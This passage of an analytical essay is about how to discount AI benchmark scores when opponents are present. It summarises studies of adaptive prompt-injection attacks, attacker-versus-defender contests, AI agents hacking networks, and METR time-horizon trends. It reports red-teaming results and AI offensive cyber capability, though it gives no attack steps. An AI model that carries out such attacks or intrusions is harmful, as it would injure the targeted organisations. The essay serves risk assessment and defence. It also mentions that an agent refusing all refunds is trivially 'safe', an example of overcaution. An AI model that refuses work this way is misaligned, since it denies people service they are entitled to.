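| Hacking (earlier study by some of Balassone's team) | AI defenders | The network under attack | Free tools, unfamiliar networks | Cut attackers' success rates by 0–55% |
| Bargaining (Bergemann and colleagues) | o3 as the buyer | The conversation only | No special training | GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of impossible deals, and in none against four other buyers |
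| Spam filtering (Dalvi and colleagues) | Simulated spammer | The filter's exact scores | Added words | Missed spam rose from 94 of 481 messages to all 481 |

These results can't be averaged into one multiplier, because they measure different things and even a single result can give very different multipliers. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3 of 315 contests in the first round and in 53 within 15 rounds. Gemini's success rate fell from 99% to 83%, which suggests multiplying a benchmark score by 0.84. But its failures rose almost 18-fold, which matters more at the refund desk, because each failure there costs $400.

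The result also depends on who is attacking. In the password scenario, GPT-5.4 lost 6 of 60 contests when three models took turns attacking, and 14 of 60 in a later run with only Claude Opus 4.6 attacking. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* likewise found that defending models resisted fewer attacks as the attacker improved from Gemini Flash 3.6 to Gemini 4 Argon. In the same paper, an existing attack method broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the paper's own method broke 6 of the same 80 within 25 queries. That difference could be chance, but a forecaster who saw only one result wouldn't know that the other was possible.

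A benchmark score also depends on which cases the researchers chose. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. Several did well against fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. However, the fixed attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40 that the researchers picked because they were vulnerable, since running every case would have cost too much. Some of the gap therefore comes from harder cases. In a baseline test for *Adaptive Adversaries*, with the small model gpt-oss-20b on both sides, attackers won more than 70% of contests in seven of the 21 scenarios and none in three others. An average over all 21 could be badly wrong for a company whose agent does a job like one of those ten.

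It's better to use the result from the row whose opponent has similar access and makes a similar effort, and to treat it as a rough range. Sometimes the range matters less than the share of cases with an opponent. Suppose an AI attacker can break into 90% of unwatched networks. It attacks 1,000 networks, and security teams watch 400 of them. If the teams make no difference, it gets into 900. If they cut its success rate by 55%, the largest cut in the hacking study, it gets into 702. Even if they stopped 95% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it would still get into 558, because no team watches the other 600 networks.

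### Time horizons and messiness

Many forecasts of AI's impact rely on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

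An agent that succeeds 50% of the time may fail in a pattern that an opponent could exploit. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If fraud cases followed the same pattern, the agent's success rate would be zero against a fraudster who knew which cases it always gets wrong and used only those.

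*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists 16 "messiness" factors. They are the closest METR's method comes to including opponents, because one of them is a rival that exploits the agent's weaknesses. Others include a limited supply of something the agent needs, surroundings that change while it works, and no way to check its answer. The tasks had an average of 3.2 factors and never more than 8, while the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would involve between 9 and 15.

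The drop of about eight percentage points per factor is a poor discount for an opponent, and the paper doesn't suggest using it as one. Subtracting eight points from the refund agent's 95% gives a catch rate of 87% and a profit of about $3,600, but the shop actually loses $145. The method applies the same discount for an opponent as for a missing answer key. The paper also warns that the researchers chose factors they expected to be difficult for the models of the time, so the adjustment may not suit later models.

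People's guesses about what makes a task harder for AI can also be wrong. When the researchers scrambled the file names in a search task and gave less specific instructions, human experts took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had named a report, and o1 often searched for that exact name, found nothing and guessed.

According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also added work that requires judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026)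 reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These additions bring METR's tests closer to real work, but neither task includes an opponent working against the model.

### Lower, or only later?

Discounting a benchmark score can mean predicting that a system will perform worse than the score suggests throughout its use, or that it will reach that level later. A forecast should separate the two, because a delay is temporary.

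The effect of messiness on AI performance has been more like a delay. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. This is a fair criticism of reading the headline figure as a measure of ordinary work. But models weren't improving more slowly on the messier tasks. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

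If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, a forecaster can convert a shorter horizon into a delay. Suppose a model's horizon on messy work is a quarter as long as on METR's tasks. Catching up would take two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is only about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

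AI also improved quickly on cyber tests without active defenders. In the study by Sperisen and colleagues, people using chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder puzzles, but by April 2026 an AI agent could solve them all. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of complete attacks, Epoch AI lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026. By December, two models had beaten Zero Energy, the range that took five months to build. A forecast that treated the early failures as a lasting limit would have been wrong within about a year.

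We have much less reason to expect the effect of opponents to fade in this way, because opponents improve too. KataGo became stronger at ordinary Go between 2022 and 2024 and was patched for its known weaknesses, yet a newly trained adversary still beat it. In Panfilov and colleagues' tests of language models, an attacker as capable as its target succeeded about 31% of the time whether both were weak or strong. It therefore makes sense to treat the opponent discount as lasting until tests against new attackers show otherwise. For hacking, nobody seems to have tested successive models against the same human security team, so we don't know whether that obstacle is shrinking as quickly as the others did.

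*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a long delay. It argues that AI's effects will arrive gradually, as electricity's did, because people and organisations take a long time to change how they work. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Companies are also slow to hand over work in which mistakes are dangerous, even after a model can do it.

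This argument fits a hospital or a bank better than a criminal, who doesn't need a regulator's approval or a staff training programme. If attackers adopt AI sooner than defenders, slow adoption makes the opponent problem worse for a while. But criminals don't get every new AI capability immediately either. The attackers the UK's cyber agency saw in autumn 2026 mostly used cheap open models and existing tools.

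### The case against discounting

Recent forecasts mostly underestimated AI progress, which matters when deciding how much to discount a benchmark score. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

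His own forecasts were also too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR put a new model at about 12 hours, though with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

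Todd's worst forecast gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. He had discounted AI's success on hard problems with known answers because he thought there might be a large gap between solving those and having new insights. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. In a 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for a result of that kind was about 2054.

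Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI scored a survey about progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath and fairly close on most other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

This is a strong argument against discounting every score out of general caution, but a much weaker one against the opponent discount. Most of the forecasts Todd reviewed were about passive tasks, such as proving theorems, where no opponent is trying to make the AI fail. Some of his examples involve real use, and they also beat expectations. AI was assisting with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%. But forecasters who expected little effect on employment and GDP by now were right, which fits a delay between AI becoming capable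 of something and the economy making use of it.

Forecasters can account for both points by applying the discount to the score they expect when the system is in use. If a model is improving quickly, today's score is already too low, and discounting it for opponents makes the forecast worse. For the refund desk, better models would quickly fix most of the remaining errors on honest requests, which are worth $245 in total. They might also catch more fraud, but the fraudsters would have access to better models too.

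Discounting a benchmark score too much can also be dangerous. A shop misses some savings if a forecaster underestimates a refund agent, but if a forecaster discounts an AI attacker's score too much because the tests had no defenders, companies may put off the repairs that would have kept it out. When the evidence for a discount is equally thin, it therefore makes sense to discount a forecast of harm less readily than a forecast of benefit.

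### Questions to ask of a benchmark

1. Who gains if the system fails, and how many of the cases will come from them? If the answer is nobody, the opponent discount is zero, although the score may still be wrong for other reasons.
2. Could anyone in the test see the system's replies and try again? A result should come with the number of attempts it allowed.
3. Did the attackers prepare for this model or an older one? It also helps to know how many kinds of attacker took part. For each defending model in *Adaptive Adversaries*, three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one found alone, although they also had three times as many contests.
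4. What were the worst results? Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running an agent several times on each task and reporting the worst performance and the frequency of serious security failures along with the average.
5. How old are the attacks? Abdelnabi and colleagues note that researchers used intrusion-detection data from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although it was out of date within two years. They suggest managing a security benchmark like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things.
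6. Does the same test measure both useful work and resistance to attack? An agent that refuses every refund request is perfectly safe from fraud. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that no existing benchmark checks whether an agent is both effective at security tasks and safe to deploy.
7. What does one failure cost, and does anything outside the model limit it? This usually isn't in the benchmark at all, but at the refund desk it made more difference than any plausible change in accuracy.

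### What should change the discount

The discount should shrink if skilled outsiders who have time to study the system and a reward for breaking it keep failing with different methods. A hundred failed attempts suggest that the success rate of those methods is below about 3%, but they are weak evidence about methods nobody tried. Live results are better evidence. If a shop has used its agent for six months, random checks show no rise in fraud, and fraudsters have had good reason to try, the agent is probably holding up. A new limit on losses should also reduce the discount immediately, even if the agent has not improved.

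For an AI attacker, the best evidence would come from having the same model attack the same network with and without a competent security team defending it. If the model did equally well both times, scores from undefended ranges would need little correction for networks like that one.

The discount should be larger if losses rise while the number of honest requests and the agent's accuracy on them stay the same, since ordinary change would probably affect the honest requests too. It should also grow if many unrelated accounts tell the same story, which suggests that someone has found a trick and shared it. The release of a similar model with downloadable weights should increase it too, because attackers can then practise in private.

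Attackers can improve even when the system they are attacking stays the same. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, attackers did better on later scenarios when they kept updating a collection of strategies from earlier ones. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on what another model had already done to a target. A company that has only partly cleaned up after an attack should therefore expect the next attacker to do better than its tests predict.
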